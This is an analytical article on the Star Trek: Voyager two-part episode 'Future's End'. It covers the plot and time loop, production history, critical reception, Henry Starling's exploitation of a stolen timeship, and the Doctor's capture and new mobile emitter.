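# Star Trek: Voyager's "Future's End": a computer mogul with stolen future technology and a hologram who leaves sickbay

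## The story, its time loop and how the episodes were made

"Future's End" is a two-part story in the third season of *Star Trek: Voyager*, an American science-fiction series. The UPN network first aired it on 6 and 13 November 1996. In the story, a 24th-century starship falls through time to Los Angeles in 1996, where a businessman has built a computer company on technology from a crashed 29th-century ship. Brannon Braga and Joe Menosky wrote both parts. David Livingston directed the first and Cliff Bole the second.

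Voyager is a starship commanded by Captain Kathryn Janeway (Kate Mulgrew). It belongs to Starfleet, which explores and defends space for the Federation, a union of planets that includes Earth. When the series begins, Voyager is chasing a ship crewed by renegades called the Maquis, and both ships end up on the far side of the galaxy, tens of thousands of light-years from home. The two crews have to share Voyager and find a way back.

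Voyager's physician, the Doctor (played by Robert Picardo), is the ship's Emergency Medical Hologram (EMH), a medical program with a projected body. A hologram in *Star Trek* is a computer-run figure made of light and force fields. It can touch and be touched, but it needs projectors around it. Keith R.A. DeCandido notes in Reactor's *Future's End, Part II* that before these episodes, this limited the Doctor to sickbay and the holodeck, a room that projects simulated places.

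### The plot

The first part opens in 1967, when a young hippie camping in the mountains of California sees a small ship fall out of the sky. In the 24th century, the same ship, the *Aeon*, comes out of a rift in space and opens fire on Voyager. The *Aeon* is a one-man timeship from the 29th century. Its pilot, Captain Braxton (Allan G. Royal), says Voyager will cause an explosion that wipes out the solar system in his time, so he has to destroy Voyager first. Voyager fights back, Braxton loses control, and the rift pulls in both ships. Voyager comes out above Earth in 1996.

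Janeway goes down to Los Angeles with her first officer Chakotay, her security chief Tuvok and her pilot Tom Paris. She finds Braxton homeless and half mad, because for him the crash happened almost thirty years ago. Henry Starling (Ed Begley Jr.), the hippie who reached the *Aeon* before Braxton could, now runs the computer company Chronowerx and means to fly the timeship into the future. Rain Robinson (Sarah Silverman), an astronomer whose laboratory Starling funds, has spotted Voyager in orbit and told others. Starling sends a gunman after her, but Paris and Tuvok help her escape.

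Janeway and Chakotay break into Starling's office, and he catches them. Voyager drops low over the city to beam them out with its transporter, which takes people apart in one place and reassembles them in another. Starling uses the beam to steal about a fifth of the ship's database, along with the Doctor. Someone at a backyard barbecue films Voyager overhead, and the footage makes the news.

In the second part, Robinson lures Starling to a meeting. He brings the Doctor, who is wearing a mobile emitter, a palm-sized 29th-century device that lets him exist away from fixed projectors. The crew beam Starling up, but a device he carries cripples the shuttle that Chakotay and the engineer B'Elanna Torres are flying. The two crash in Arizona, where an anti-government militia holds them until Tuvok and the Doctor arrive. Starling's henchman beams him back to Earth. A decoy truck draws Paris and Robinson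 into the desert, and Starling flies the *Aeon* out through the side of his building.

Voyager's weapons are out of order, so Janeway rigs a torpedo for manual launch, and it destroys the *Aeon*. Recaps differ on who fires it. ReviewBoy's *Future's End, Part II*, a retelling from memory, says Janeway does, while Reactor says Tuvok does. A second Braxton then appears and leads Voyager back to where and when it first met the timeship. Janeway asks him to leave Voyager at Earth instead. He refuses, citing the Temporal Prime Directive, the future Starfleet's rule against altering history. The Doctor keeps the emitter.

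### The causal loop

A causal loop is a chain of events in which a later event helps to cause an earlier one that leads back to it. Braxton explains his to Janeway and Chakotay in a Los Angeles alley, with a chalk diagram: A leads to B, B to C, and C to A again. His speech appears, in a translation from Italian and so not word for word, in a magazine essay by Signorini, in *Italian Star Trek Magazine Story*. With the dates filled in, the loop goes like this:

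1. In the 29th century an explosion destroys the solar system, and Braxton finds a piece of Voyager's hull in the debris.
2. He concludes that Voyager is to blame and flies back to the 24th century to destroy it.
3. Voyager resists. The fight throws the *Aeon* back to 1967 and Voyager to 1996.
4. Starling takes the crashed *Aeon*, exploits its technology for almost thirty years, and in 1996 launches it for the 29th century.
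5. He doesn't know how to recalibrate the ship for the journey, so his arrival sets off the explosion, and Braxton finds the hull fragment.

So Braxton causes the disaster by trying to prevent it. He is also responsible for his evidence against Voyager, since the ship would have been nowhere near Starling's launch if he had left it alone. How the fragment got into the 29th century is less clear. By 1996 Braxton believes the explosion will destroy Voyager too. DeCandido, writing at Reactor, guesses that Chakotay originally carried out his backup plan of ramming the *Aeon*, and that it failed.

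By the time Janeway understands the loop, the attack and the crash have already happened, and the launch is the only part she can still interrupt. Her torpedo hits the *Aeon* after it leaves Earth but before it enters the rift, so Starling never reaches the future and the explosion never happens.

This creates a new problem, because without an explosion Braxton had no reason to attack, and Voyager should never have left the 24th century. The second Braxton seems to confirm this. When Janeway tells him that he tried to destroy her ship and ended up homeless in 1996, he answers, in ReviewBoy's wording, "I never experienced that timeline." He has come only because his colleagues, who can scan time much as Voyager scans space, noticed a starship where it didn't belong. The official StarTrek.com synopsis, which survives as TrekCore's *Future's End Part II Synopsis*, attributes the difference to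 Starling's destruction, which altered the timeline and changed this Braxton's past. Voyager's past evidently didn't change, since the crew remember everything and the Doctor is still wearing a device that came from a crash this Braxton never had.

DeCandido writes in Reactor that the ending "doesn't even try to make sense", and he asks whether Chronowerx has vanished as well. A reader replied under the review that people in the franchise usually survive the loss of their own timeline if time travel has removed them from it, as an alternate version of the officer Tasha Yar does in the earlier *Star Trek* episode "Yesterday's Enterprise". That rule would cover the crew and the emitter, but not Chronowerx, which never left its own timeline.

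Signorini traces the problem to logic. Causation normally behaves like the relation "less than". If A causes B, then B does not cause A, and if A causes B and B causes C, then A causes C. Braxton's circle breaks these rules because A causes C and C also causes A. Signorini suggests that Braxton's kind of causality is more like "less than or equal to", under which everything stands in the relation to itself, so an event can be its own cause. This is close but not quite right, because if A ≤ B, B ≤ C and C ≤ A, then all three are equal, and the explosion, the attack and the launch are not one event. The loop requires two different events to cause each other, which no ordering of that sort permits.

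Signorini also argues that the circle was never truly closed, because a closed circle would have no exit and Janeway finds one. A tennis rally starts with a serve, even if someone who catches a few seconds of it on television might suppose it had no beginning. (Janeway is practising her serve just before the *Aeon* attacks, which Signorini takes as a hint.) In the same way, some earlier accident could have started the loop, after which events repeated many times with small differences until Janeway did something unpredictable. Viewers would be watching the last lap. Signorini admits that this is hypothetical, and no line reported in the recaps of either part mentions earlier laps. The theory does allow the computer to have an original inventor, who would have built it centuries later than in our history, with each lap then moving the date earlier.

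The series never settled the matter. When Braxton returns in the fifth-season episode "Relativity", played by Bruce McGill, he seems to remember being stranded in the 20th century after all.

### Writing and filming

Only Braga and Menosky are credited as writers, but according to Memory Alpha, the fan-written *Star Trek* encyclopedia, Braga later called the script a group effort that also involved the executive producer Rick Berman and the other staff writers. The final draft dates from 5 August 1996.

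Braga planned a four-part story, but the studio rejected it, as Darren Mooney recounts in the m0vie blog's *Star Trek* review of the second episode. The plan shrank to three parts and then to two. The writers dropped a sequence in which a gang ambushes a convenience store with Tuvok and Paris inside, and the militia story was reduced to a few short scenes. The writers also considered taking Robinson along to the future, but Reactor reports that Berman vetoed the idea.

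The light tone was a reaction to an unhappy year. During the second season, the producer Michael Piller had pushed for long-running storylines about conflict with the Maquis and an alien enemy, the Kazon, which interested few of the writers. Piller then left, and Jeri Taylor ran the series with Braga as the rising writer. Braga said that the staff were tired of "angst-ridden characters" and decided to write what they would enjoy. He called the result "a romp" and said the fun was in seeing the crew in a society that viewers would recognise as their own. Taylor wanted it for the November sweeps, one of the periods when audience figures mattered most to American broadcasters.

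The crew filmed on location around Los Angeles for five days, including at the Santa Monica Pier. On 14 August they shot the exterior of the Griffith Observatory, where Robinson works. For the Chronowerx headquarters, the effects team photographed the Transit Building downtown and altered the pictures. The hangar is a real laboratory down the coast, with the timeship added by computer. Tim Russ, who played Tuvok, remembered the shoot as the most enjoyable of the series, partly because Tuvok's cap meant he didn't have to wear the pointed ears.

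Setting the story in the viewers' own year conflicted with the franchise's earlier dates. "Space Seed", a 1967 episode of the original series, had placed the Eugenics Wars, a world conflict involving the tyrant Khan Noonien Singh, in the 1990s, so they should have been under way or just over when Janeway lands. Nobody in "Future's End" mentions them, and Los Angeles looks untouched. Taylor told a convention audience that the wars obviously weren't happening and that the writers "chose not to falsify our present". Braga thought that including them would be strange. Memory Alpha also records a practical reason. The producers' research showed that most viewers watched irregularly, and the writers didn't want to stop and explain a thirty-year-old reference to them.

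Ronald D. Moore, then writing for the sister series *Deep Space Nine*, said he was a little surprised that the episodes didn't mention the Eugenics Wars. Somebody on the production evidently remembered them, because Robinson's office contains a model of the *Botany Bay*, which left Earth just after the wars according to "Space Seed", and a photograph of its launch. The novelist Greg Cox later recast the wars as a secret history behind real events of the 1990s. He used Robinson in the books but mostly left Starling out, after a long debate with an editor over how much of "Future's End" had still happened once the timeline changed.

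The choice to show an ordinary Los Angeles seems right for this story. A city affected by Khan would have needed a different plot, and the joke of the away team passing unnoticed on the beach depends on the normal setting.

### Reception

According to Memory Alpha, the first part reached 5.6 million homes and a 9 per cent share of the audience. Taylor said it "did spectacularly well". *Star Trek Magazine* gave it five stars out of five, a first for *Voyager*, and it received an Emmy nomination for sound mixing.

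Critics tended to like the second part less. Jammer's Reviews' *Future's End, Part II* gave it two and a half stars, against an average of three for the pair, and called the militia plot a pointless digression. It also asked why people who can scan time hadn't worked out the truth before sending Braxton to attack anyone. Green (2004), in *Future's End, Part Two*, rated the episode highly but found that it "did not quite live up to Part I". DeCandido, at Reactor, scored it 6, enjoyed the Doctor's wit, and thought the militia should have been cut entirely once the writers had only two parts. The complaint about the militia is hard to dispute, since Chakotay and Torres are captured and rescued with little effect on the main plot.

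Mooney calls the second part "a blast" but has a larger objection, that *Voyager* stops developing with "Future's End". On this view, the story set a formula of big two-part adventures that could have happened to any *Star Trek* crew and that end with everything back in its place. The series returned to that formula in stories such as "Year of Hell" and "The Killing Game". The homecoming is the best evidence for this, because Janeway reaches Earth, the whole aim of the series, and gives it up after a two-line exchange with Braxton. Mooney allows for the mobile emitter as an exception, since the Doctor kept it for the rest of the show's run.

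The formula also required a single memorable villain. The m0vie blog's review of the first part compares Starling to a James Bond adversary and notes that earlier *Star Trek* had mostly used enemies who represented whole alien empires. Braga was proud of the change and called Starling "our first great Voyager villain".

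## How Henry Starling builds a computer company from a stolen timeship

In 1967 Starling happens to be alone in the High Sierras, drumming on his pots to a portable radio, when the signal drops out and the *Aeon* crashes nearby. The ship is empty because Braxton beamed out before the impact. Two years later Starling introduces the first "isograted circuit", evidently the show's version of the integrated circuit. According to *Henry Starling*, a copy of Memory Alpha's article on the character, an equally large advance followed every few years.

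By 1996 Starling has an office full of awards, and Janeway remarks on the size of his ego. One photograph shows him shaking hands with Richard Nixon. The production made it by retouching a 1970 picture of Nixon with Elvis Presley. The prop certificates, which later went to auction, include a "Man of the Year" award from Silicon Valley, several honours for philanthropy and a bachelor's degree dated 1992, more than twenty years after his first breakthrough. The late degree fits a character who never had to invent anything, though set dressing is poor evidence of what the writers intended.

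Sources disagree on how Starling got the technology out of the ship. In ReviewBoy's retelling, he tells Janeway that he has "cannibalized the ship itself" as far as he can. TrekCore's profile says he didn't physically scavenge it but used its databases and equipment to work out what the industry of his own day could make and sell. The *Aeon* still flies in 1996, so he either left the vital parts alone or put them back. TrekCore's version also helps answer a complaint on TV Tropes, a fan-written catalogue of plot devices, that Starling's 1996 looks no more advanced than the real one even though the equipment in his office could have transformed several industries. Some of that equipment may have been beyond the manufacturing of the time, since a 1980s factory could perhaps build a laptop from 29th-century notes but could hardly build a hologram projector.

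The supply eventually runs out, and an early scene hints at this before Starling admits it. He lays a new chip on a glass table and tells an employee named Jim that it's "crap". He complains that the components aren't packed densely enough, that the voltage varies too much, and that he doesn't even like the colour. The chip is meant for the HyperPro PC, due out within six months. Starling says that with a chip like this they will have to rename the computer the Edsel, after Ford's best-known failure. He tells Jim to lose sleep over the problem and report by the middle of next week.

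This is more than a joke about a bullying boss, because Starling later tells Janeway that the ship has nothing left on which to base a commercial product. Memory Alpha is inconsistent about whether Chronowerx or a competitor designed the chip, but it presumably didn't come from the *Aeon*. Starling can tell that the chip isn't good enough, but he can make a better one only by finding more technology to copy, so he plans to fly to the 29th century and bring some back.

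### Keeping the secret

Starling has evidently expected visitors for a long time. He gave Rain Robinson, the astronomer he funds, the frequency profile of a gamma emission and asked her to notify him if she picked it up. She doesn't know that it comes from a starship's engines. When the source appears 20,000 kilometres above North America, she wants to call NASA. Starling keeps the conversation friendly, joking about whether E.T. would like his wine, but asks her to tell nobody until they have more data.

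This arrangement is clever because Robinson doesn't know the secret and so can't reveal it. But she is also a scientist who thinks she has found something wonderful, so she sends the object a greeting and contacts other astronomers. Starling then calls her a security risk. His henchman, Dunbar, goes to the observatory with a 29th-century weapon and vaporises a pickup truck.

Most of Starling's other defences also come from the *Aeon*. A force field surrounds the ship. When Voyager's crew get past it and try to beam the timeship away, Starling turns their transporter beam into a data link and copies their files. He learns from them that Voyager was launched in 2371. He had assumed that his visitors came from the 29th century, and is delighted to have the "home field advantage", with tools some five hundred years ahead of theirs. Later, when Janeway holds him prisoner, Dunbar uses the *Aeon*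 and a Chronowerx satellite to beam him out through Voyager's shields.

TV Tropes objects that a man with 20th-century computer skills shouldn't be able to break into an unfamiliar starship so easily, even with better equipment. That's fair, and the script never really explains how he does it. But Starling does fail when he needs to understand his equipment. He carries a tricorder, a handheld Starfleet scanner, and expects it to block Voyager's transporter. It cripples a shuttle but doesn't save him from capture. When he complains, Janeway tells him that it works perfectly and he just doesn't know how to use it.

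The same thing happens on a larger scale at the end. When Braxton flew the *Aeon*, its weapon was tearing Voyager's hull apart at the molecular level, but Starling, flying the same ship, can't stop one torpedo launched by hand. Janeway has been warning him that he can't calibrate the ship for time travel, and the way he uses its equipment suggests that she's right.

### The argument in sickbay

The second part has Voyager capture Starling and then lose him again, which the m0vie blog explains as a way of getting him and Janeway into one room. ReviewBoy gives the fullest account of what they say there, though he wrote it from memory and the wording is approximate. Janeway wants the timeship. Starling replies that he has rigged it, and that Los Angeles will be a giant parking lot if she goes near it. She asks whether anything matters to him at all. "The betterment of mankind!" he says, and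 his case for this goes roughly as follows:

1. His products benefit the whole world. Without him there would be no laptops, no internet and no bar code readers.
2. It therefore doesn't matter how he got the technology. Janeway objects that he should never have had it, and he calls this "irrelevant".
3. One trip to the future would supply the next ten computer revolutions, which makes it worth the danger. Janeway says that the explosion could kill billions of people, including him. He is "willing to take that risk". She answers that in her time "no human being would dream of endangering the future" for an advantage in the present.
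4. He replies that the future she is talking about is 900 years away and he can't be concerned with it. He has a company to run, and a world of living people who look to him to improve their lives.

Janeway doesn't argue any further. She switches his force field back on, tells him that Chronowerx stock is about to crash, and walks out.

Starling sums up his first point with the line "What's good for Chronowerx is good for everybody." This is probably a deliberate echo of "What's good for General Motors is good for the country", though only the wording supports that. The saying is usually attributed to Charles Wilson, the head of General Motors, whom President Eisenhower nominated as defence secretary in 1953, but it slightly misquotes him. When a senator asked whether he could make a decision that hurt the company, Wilson said that he could, but that he couldn't imagine having to, because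 he had long thought that what was good for the country was good for General Motors, and vice versa. Unlike Starling, then, Wilson at least said he would decide against his company if he had to. The m0vie blog calls Starling's line "the refrain of the industrialist" without mentioning Wilson.

TrekToday's *Retro Review* of the second part makes the best case for Starling. Everyone watching has benefited from the computer boom. He shows no sign of wanting to run for president or overthrow anybody, and his products come with no ideological demands. The reviewer admits that she would be distraught to give up her laptop and phone even if someone proved that they would blow up the solar system in 900 years, and compares this to people who keep flying and buying cheap clothes despite knowing what emissions do to the climate. Her admission makes Starling's indifference look much less unusual.

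But laptops already exist by 1996, and canceling one flight, which is all Janeway wants, wouldn't take them away. Starling has to weigh the explosion against the value of the products he hasn't brought back yet, and he can't establish that value by pointing to his past products. He has also just threatened to destroy Los Angeles, which is full of the customers he claims to be serving.

Starling has more of a point about the theft where his computers are concerned, since they work just as well with a stolen design. But the theft does make the flight more dangerous, even if he feels no guilt about it. Someone who had built the *Aeon* would know how to fly it, and Starling doesn't because he stole it.

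It's also unclear whether Starling believes in the danger. Earlier in the episode he tells the Doctor that Janeway's warning is "just smoke" and that she has come to steal his timeship, and *Henry Starling* describes his view the same way. But in sickbay he takes a different position, saying he accepts the risk. He has some reason to be suspicious. Janeway broke into his office, started copying his files, tried to beam the timeship away and is now demanding it again. In ReviewBoy's account, she asserts that the explosion will happen but offers him nothing he could check.

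Even so, Starling should have wanted to check Janeway's warning. His remark about 900 years is the weakest part of his case, because he plans to travel that far ahead himself. If she is right, he will die on arrival, along with everyone who might have had technology worth taking, so a purely selfish man would have postponed the launch.

Janeway's answer to Starling is not very good. She tells him how people behave in her century, which he has no reason to care about. She could have said that killing someone in the 29th century is just as bad as killing someone in 1996, which is presumably what she believes. She has also been in a similar position. At the start of the story, Braxton warned her about this same explosion, and she refused to let him destroy Voyager on a stranger's word. But Braxton wanted her whole crew to die and was wrong about the cause, while Janeway is only asking Starling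 to stay at home.

Janeway's conduct elsewhere is harder to defend. When Starling catches her in his office, she says she has a starship in orbit that can vaporise the building. He points out that she would die too. "If necessary," she says, and he admires her nerve. Anyone else in the building would also have died, which makes this an extraordinary threat from a captain worried about altering history. The threat was probably empty, because according to Memory Alpha the engineer Torres had already reported that Voyager's weapons weren't working, although it isn't clear that Janeway had heard. A bluff would be easier to excuse, and Starling threatens the whole city, but both of them are prepared to bargain with the lives of bystanders.

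Janeway offers to help Braxton in the alley, but the police arrive about his doomsday posters, and he asks her to confirm that he comes from the future. She shrugs. He runs, with the officers after him, and she says they will have to worry about him later, but nobody goes back for him. The m0vie blog calls this "not Janeway's finest hour", while allowing that Braxton did try to kill her. She couldn't have backed up his story without drawing attention to herself, and Starling might launch at any time. Still, leaving Braxton behind was careless as well as unkind, because he is the one person in 1996 who knows how to operate the *Aeon* properly, and he has already spent time in a psychiatric institution for telling the truth.

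None of this rescues Starling's argument. Janeway is right that he shouldn't launch, and he has no good answer to her on that point.

### Was the computer revolution supposed to happen?

Janeway and Chakotay discover the origin of the computer industry while searching Starling's files, and reviewers interpret the scene differently. Green (2004), in *Future's End Part One*, writes that the computer revolution "wasn't supposed to happen". TrekToday's *Retro Review* of the first part agrees and attributes the statement to Janeway. In Memory Alpha's summary, the two officers realise that much of their own history is based on the technology Starling released. The Armchair Squid's *Star Trek: Future's End* (2026) makes the milder claim that computing advanced faster than it should have.

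Green and Memory Alpha can both be right. The likeliest reading is that the computer age shouldn't have happened as it did, because it came from a ship that didn't belong in 1967, but that it still became part of the past Janeway and Chakotay learned about at school. Janeway's remark in sickbay about technology Starling "never should have had" fits this. But no recap mentions a character who has seen a history without Chronowerx, so "supposed to" seems to be a judgement about where the technology came from, and is little evidence of when computers would have arrived otherwise.

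If the computer boom is part of Voyager's past as well as ours, Starling's interference can't explain why our world never had the Eugenics Wars, though Green and TrekToday both suggest it does.

The fourth edition of the *Star Trek Encyclopedia*, quoted in *Henry Starling*, calls the fate of the 20th-century events unclear, so it is also uncertain what happens to the computer industry after Starling dies. His innovations may all have disappeared, although the Doctor's mobile emitter did not, which suggests that some effects of the 1967 crash remained.

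The emitter isn't strong evidence about Chronowerx, which stayed behind in 1996. The company might have carried on without its founder, or it might never have existed. A reply under the m0vie blog's review of the first part takes the second view, arguing that if Braxton was never stranded, Starling never had a timeship and the modern world must have come about naturally. That is the tidiest answer. It credits the laptop to its real inventors and would make Starling's boast false in the new timeline, since laptops and the internet would have arrived without him. The episodes don't confirm it, and Voyager's return with working computers would fit either outcome.

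### Casting and readings

Ed Begley Jr. was one of Hollywood's best-known environmental activists, and Rick Berman joked that nobody could be better suited to play Starling, a man who would wreck the environment of an entire solar system. Begley had watched the original series as a teenager and was glad to play "someone completely unlike me". He loved the idea that Starling had caused the computer boom by cannibalising a starship, and that the character begins as a hippie and ends up as "this slick guy". In interviews quoted by Memory Alpha, he said that Starling's actions force the audience to think about how what happens now affects "our own, very real future", which is close to TrekToday's comparison with climate change.

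Braga said he wanted large concepts and "an epic villain" to go with them. The m0vie blog treats Starling as the prototype for several later antagonists, including Annorax in "Year of Hell", who also does enormous damage with a machine that alters time.

Green thought that Begley "very nearly stole the show" as a chief executive who was affable and threatening at once. She also joked that the 1967 crash lets Bill Gates take over the world, and TrekToday calls Starling "a hippie Bill Gates". TV Tropes thinks he is probably based on Steve Jobs. The m0vie blog mentions both men and the villain of the James Bond film *A View to a Kill*, another murderous technology tycoon. Gates was the obvious comparison in 1996, when Microsoft dominated personal computing, but Starling's path from the counterculture to a computer company is much more like Jobs's. Braga, Berman and Begley mention neither man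 in the comments on Starling that Memory Alpha collects, and the character is probably a composite of what television viewers thought a computer billionaire was like.

Mooney, at the m0vie blog, has the most developed reading. He calls Starling "the avatar of capitalism", a man who finds something wonderful and immediately thinks of exploiting it. The timeship crashes in 1967, the year of the Summer of Love, and that October hippies in San Francisco held a mock funeral for their own movement. Starling turns from hippie into yuppie, and a tattoo on his arm is the only trace of who he was. Since *Star Trek* came out of the optimism of the 1960s, Mooney sees him as a betrayal of what the franchise stood for. Robinson is his opposite, still driving a Volkswagen van and looking at the stars. She tells Paris that he is unusual because he seems to care about something more than his "own little life".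 The reading works well, though the opening scene shows a young man with long hair and a radio, and viewers have to decide for themselves whether he ever had any ideals to betray.

Mooney's other argument is more about the series than about Starling. In 1989 the political theorist Francis Fukuyama suggested that history might be ending, in the sense that liberal democracy had won the contest of ideas and would be the final form of government. Mooney finds the same confidence in "Future's End". Earlier *Star Trek* crews protected the past so that their own present would survive, but their future was open. Here an officer arrives from the 29th century to keep the 24th on course, so the Federation must last at least five hundred more years without any great upheaval. This reading fits the ending better than the rest of the story, in which an explosion destroys that future. It also fits Starling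 rather well, because he never doubts that the 29th century will be there when he arrives and that he can take its technology.

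## The Doctor's capture and the device that lets him leave sickbay

Voyager's arrival in Starling's time lets him steal from the future again. Near the end of the first part, he takes the Doctor along with the ship's files. According to Memory Alpha's *Future's End (episode)*, Kes, the Doctor's assistant, calls the bridge from sickbay to report that his program is gone, and the Doctor finds himself in Starling's office. This is the Doctor's only scene in the first part.

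Torres later reconstructs some of the missing files but can't get the Doctor back. This annoyed ReviewBoy, who pointed out that downloading a file normally copies it and leaves the original in place. DeCandido, at Reactor, left viewers to decide whether Starling had erased the originals or the writers didn't understand downloading. One of his readers suggested that Starling clicked "move" instead of "copy".

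Mistake or not, the story depends on the Doctor's program moving instead of being copied. If Starling had only copied it, Voyager would still have its doctor and Los Angeles would have a second one. Starling could still hurt the second Doctor, and the crew would have to decide whether they owed him a rescue, but they wouldn't be missing anybody. Since there is only one Doctor, Starling can kidnap him much as he could kidnap Paris or Tuvok. Voyager also loses its physician, so Kes has to revive the unconscious Starling without him.

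Moving a file between ordinary computers usually means copying it and deleting the original, so one could ask whether the figure in Starling's office is the same Doctor or a replacement. Nobody in the recaps raises this question. The Doctor does travel by transporter beam, though, and the series ordinarily treats the human crew as the same people after beaming.

Later episodes mostly stick to the idea that the Doctor can be in only one place. In the sixth-season episode "Life Line" he asks Janeway to send him across the galaxy as a data stream, and *Star Trek Voyager Rewatch Life Line* (2021) notes that this would leave the ship without its doctor for a month. The usual explanation is that his program is too big for Voyager's computer to hold a usable backup. That fits "The Swarm", shown shortly before "Future's End", in which he lost two and a half years of memories, but not the fourth-season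 episode "Living Witness", in which aliens find a backup of him centuries later and switch it on.

### The interrogation

Starling asks the Doctor how it's going, and the Doctor replies, in ReviewBoy's approximate wording, "I find your interest in my well-being to be less than genuine." Starling already knows a good deal about the Doctor from the stolen program, but he failed to download Janeway's psychological profile and wants the Doctor to supply it. The Doctor instead diagnoses Starling with paranoia and recommends one of southern California's many psychotherapists.

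When Starling insists, the Doctor tells him, "I'm a doctor, not a database." Starling replies, "I'd say you're a little bit of both."

The Doctor's line is a variation on a famous *Star Trek* joke. Leonard McCoy, the ship's doctor in the original series, played by DeForest Kelley, often protested that he was a doctor and not something else. Picardo had used the joke before he knew it came from the original series. In the StarTrek.com interview *Voyager's Caretaker*, he recalls ending his audition by improvising "I'm a doctor, not a nightlight", which got a big laugh and won him the job the next day.

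Starling's answer is partly true, because the Doctor is a computer program that contains a vast amount of medical knowledge. But Starling has to ask him for the profile, just as he would have to ask a human doctor what they remember about a patient. If the Doctor were simply a database, Starling could look up the profile without the Doctor's approval. The refusal is better evidence for the Doctor's side of the argument than the joke is, although it isn't conclusive, since a locked file could also keep Starling from getting the information.

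Starling then makes a veiled threat. The Doctor replies that he feels no pain and doesn't fear death, so Starling clicks a mouse button and makes him feel what a human would feel if they were on fire. "I never realized," the Doctor gasps. When he asks how, Starling says he reconfigured the Doctor's tactile sensors, which was "easy as proverbial pie". The torture ends when Rain Robinson calls. A reader at Reactor observed that this is the third time the show has presented the Doctor as feeling pain for the first time, though his amnesia might excuse it.

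A change to his sensors could explain why the Doctor's program receives an extreme signal, but not why the signal hurts. Viewers see Picardo in agony and hear the Doctor describe the sensation, but a program built to imitate a person could show and describe pain without feeling it. The Doctor's surprise is slight evidence that he does feel it, because he had just denied that he could feel pain and now has to correct himself. However, a good enough imitation would also include surprise.

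Braga and Menosky clearly want the audience to believe the Doctor's pain is real, and reviewers generally do. When one of his readers suggested that Starling might be a genuine philanthropist, DeCandido answered that genuine philanthropists don't order murders or "torture sentient beings". The scene surely works best if the Doctor is sentient, but the writers assume this here rather than argue for it.

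Starling's choice of torture is also odd. In the same Reactor discussion, the novelist Christopher L. Bennett argued that someone who can reprogram the Doctor so easily could have made him cooperate. Bennett called choosing torture first the action of "a sadist and a bully". Perhaps Starling didn't know how to do anything else. Turning up a sensor may be much easier than finding whatever makes the Doctor loyal to Janeway, and Starling has a history of using equipment he doesn't understand. But he never seems to try another method, and he clearly enjoys torturing the Doctor.

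### The mobile emitter

After the call, Starling tells the Doctor they're going for a walk. The Doctor scoffs that he can't go anywhere without projectors, and Starling smiles. When Starling's limousine arrives for the meeting with Robinson, the Doctor gets out with a small device on his arm.

The device's full name is the autonomous self-sustaining mobile holo-emitter. According to Memory Alpha, it is wholly self-contained, with its own power supply, and carries the Doctor's program while he's away from the ship's computer. He can move into or out of it with a voice command. It was either aboard the *Aeon* or derived from that ship's technology. The first seems likelier, given how badly Starling handles everything else he took. Rick Sternbach designed the emitter, which the script describes as a thin band worn across the upper arm.

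The emitter's battery lasts remarkably long. In the fourth-season story "Year of Hell", in which Voyager slowly falls apart, the Doctor relies on the emitter for most of a year after losing sickbay. In the fifth-season episode "Timeless", the emitter still works after the ship has spent fifteen years frozen on an ice planet.

The mobile emitter can run only one hologram at a time, and the crew can't make another emitter. According to Memory Alpha, its alloy is unknown to 24th-century science. In "One", a month in a nebula makes it malfunction, and connecting it to Voyager's power system helps only for a while. In "Drone", a transporter accident contaminates it with microscopic machines from the Borg, a species that absorbs other beings into a collective, and it ends up in the brain of a new Borg. The emitter also doesn't protect the Doctor's program from attack. In "Scientific Method", it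 starts to fail because someone is deleting him, and he tries to get back to sickbay, as *Star Trek Voyager Rewatch Scientific Method* (2020) recounts.

The emitter also lets other people change what the Doctor experiences. In "Displaced", later in the third season, Torres uses it to alter his perceptions so that the crew can scan their surroundings. Her purpose is good, but her method is technically fairly similar to what Starling did with the mouse.

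The device makes the Doctor an ideal hostage for Starling, because it holds his whole program and anyone who destroys it also destroys him. "Mind your manners, Doc, or you'll be holo dust," Starling says as Robinson approaches. He then points something at the Doctor and orders her to call out her friends, or their colleague "is going to die". About an hour earlier Starling was calling the Doctor half a database, but he evidently finds it easier to think of him as alive when he can threaten to kill him.

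### Out and about

The Doctor pretends to be unimpressed by Los Angeles and tells Starling that it's "just another environment". When the crew beam Starling out of the limousine, the henchman Dunbar pulls his weapon while Robinson is still in the car. The Doctor grabs Dunbar's hand and tells Robinson to get out. Dunbar punches him in the face several times with no effect, so whatever Starling did to the Doctor's sensors has apparently worn off or been undone. The Doctor knocks Dunbar out, looks at his fist and says "Hmmm".

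The Doctor protects Robinson first, although no one has ordered him to and he could have used the fight to escape. When he meets Paris and Tuvok, he announces that he is "footloose and fancy free". Robinson, who doesn't know he is a hologram, calls him Mr Leisure Suit. The Doctor has had no proper name since the series began, and he groans that he hadn't considered that one.

In Arizona, the Doctor walks through the militia's shotgun fire to reach Chakotay and Torres. "God in heaven help us," one of the captors says. The Doctor replies that divine intervention is unlikely, stuns two of them and tells Chakotay that he is making a house call. It's a good joke because he couldn't make house calls until that day. He is safer than a human rescuer because bullets don't harm him, though a lucky shot to the emitter might have.

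The shuttle then takes him to Voyager, where, as DeCandido notes, he visits the real bridge for the first time. He had been there before only in a simulation. Chakotay immediately sends him to treat Janeway, who has hurt herself launching the torpedo. The Doctor patches her up as they walk back, though a few days earlier he would have had to wait for her in sickbay. He asks her to come to sickbay, and she says there's plenty of time for that.

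At the party that ends the story, Janeway asks the Doctor how long he'll be out and about. He says that if she means his new mobility, "that is entirely up to me." He has been able to switch himself on and off since the first season, and now he can also decide where to be. But "entirely" is too strong, because he depends on the device, and Torres is still trying to work out how it operates, so no one aboard could replace it. It can also be stolen, as happens later that season in "Alter Ego", when a hologram named Marayna takes it so that she can leave the holodeck.

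### Picardo changes his mind

Before he had the emitter, the Doctor couldn't attend "anything as simple as a staff meeting" (Sears, 2012, *Easy Out or Necessary Evil?*). Picardo says in *Voyager's Caretaker* that being stuck in sickbay set the character apart and caught the audience's imagination. So when Braga proposed the device, Picardo told him it was a bad idea, because a Doctor who could go anywhere would be "just like anybody else".

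Braga's reason was that the Doctor had become so popular that the writers wanted him in more scripts and settings. Picardo now says that the producers were completely right and that the emitter gave him many more stories. In another interview, quoted by the m0vie blog, he says, "Brannon Braga was right and I was wrong." His one complaint was that the writers could now make him spend twelve hours on the briefing room set to say a single line, which he called payback for teasing the other actors about doing the same on the bridge set.

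Mooney agrees that the change was useful, though he thinks the writers could have told many of the later stories by installing projectors wherever the Doctor needed to go. That would have required an explanation each time. Mooney also counts three episodes centred on the Doctor among the 22 produced for the third season, more than in either of the first two. This is weak evidence that the emitter helped, because "The Swarm" came before it and "Real Life" is about a family he creates on the holodeck. The benefit is clearer in later seasons, when he can go on missions by himself.

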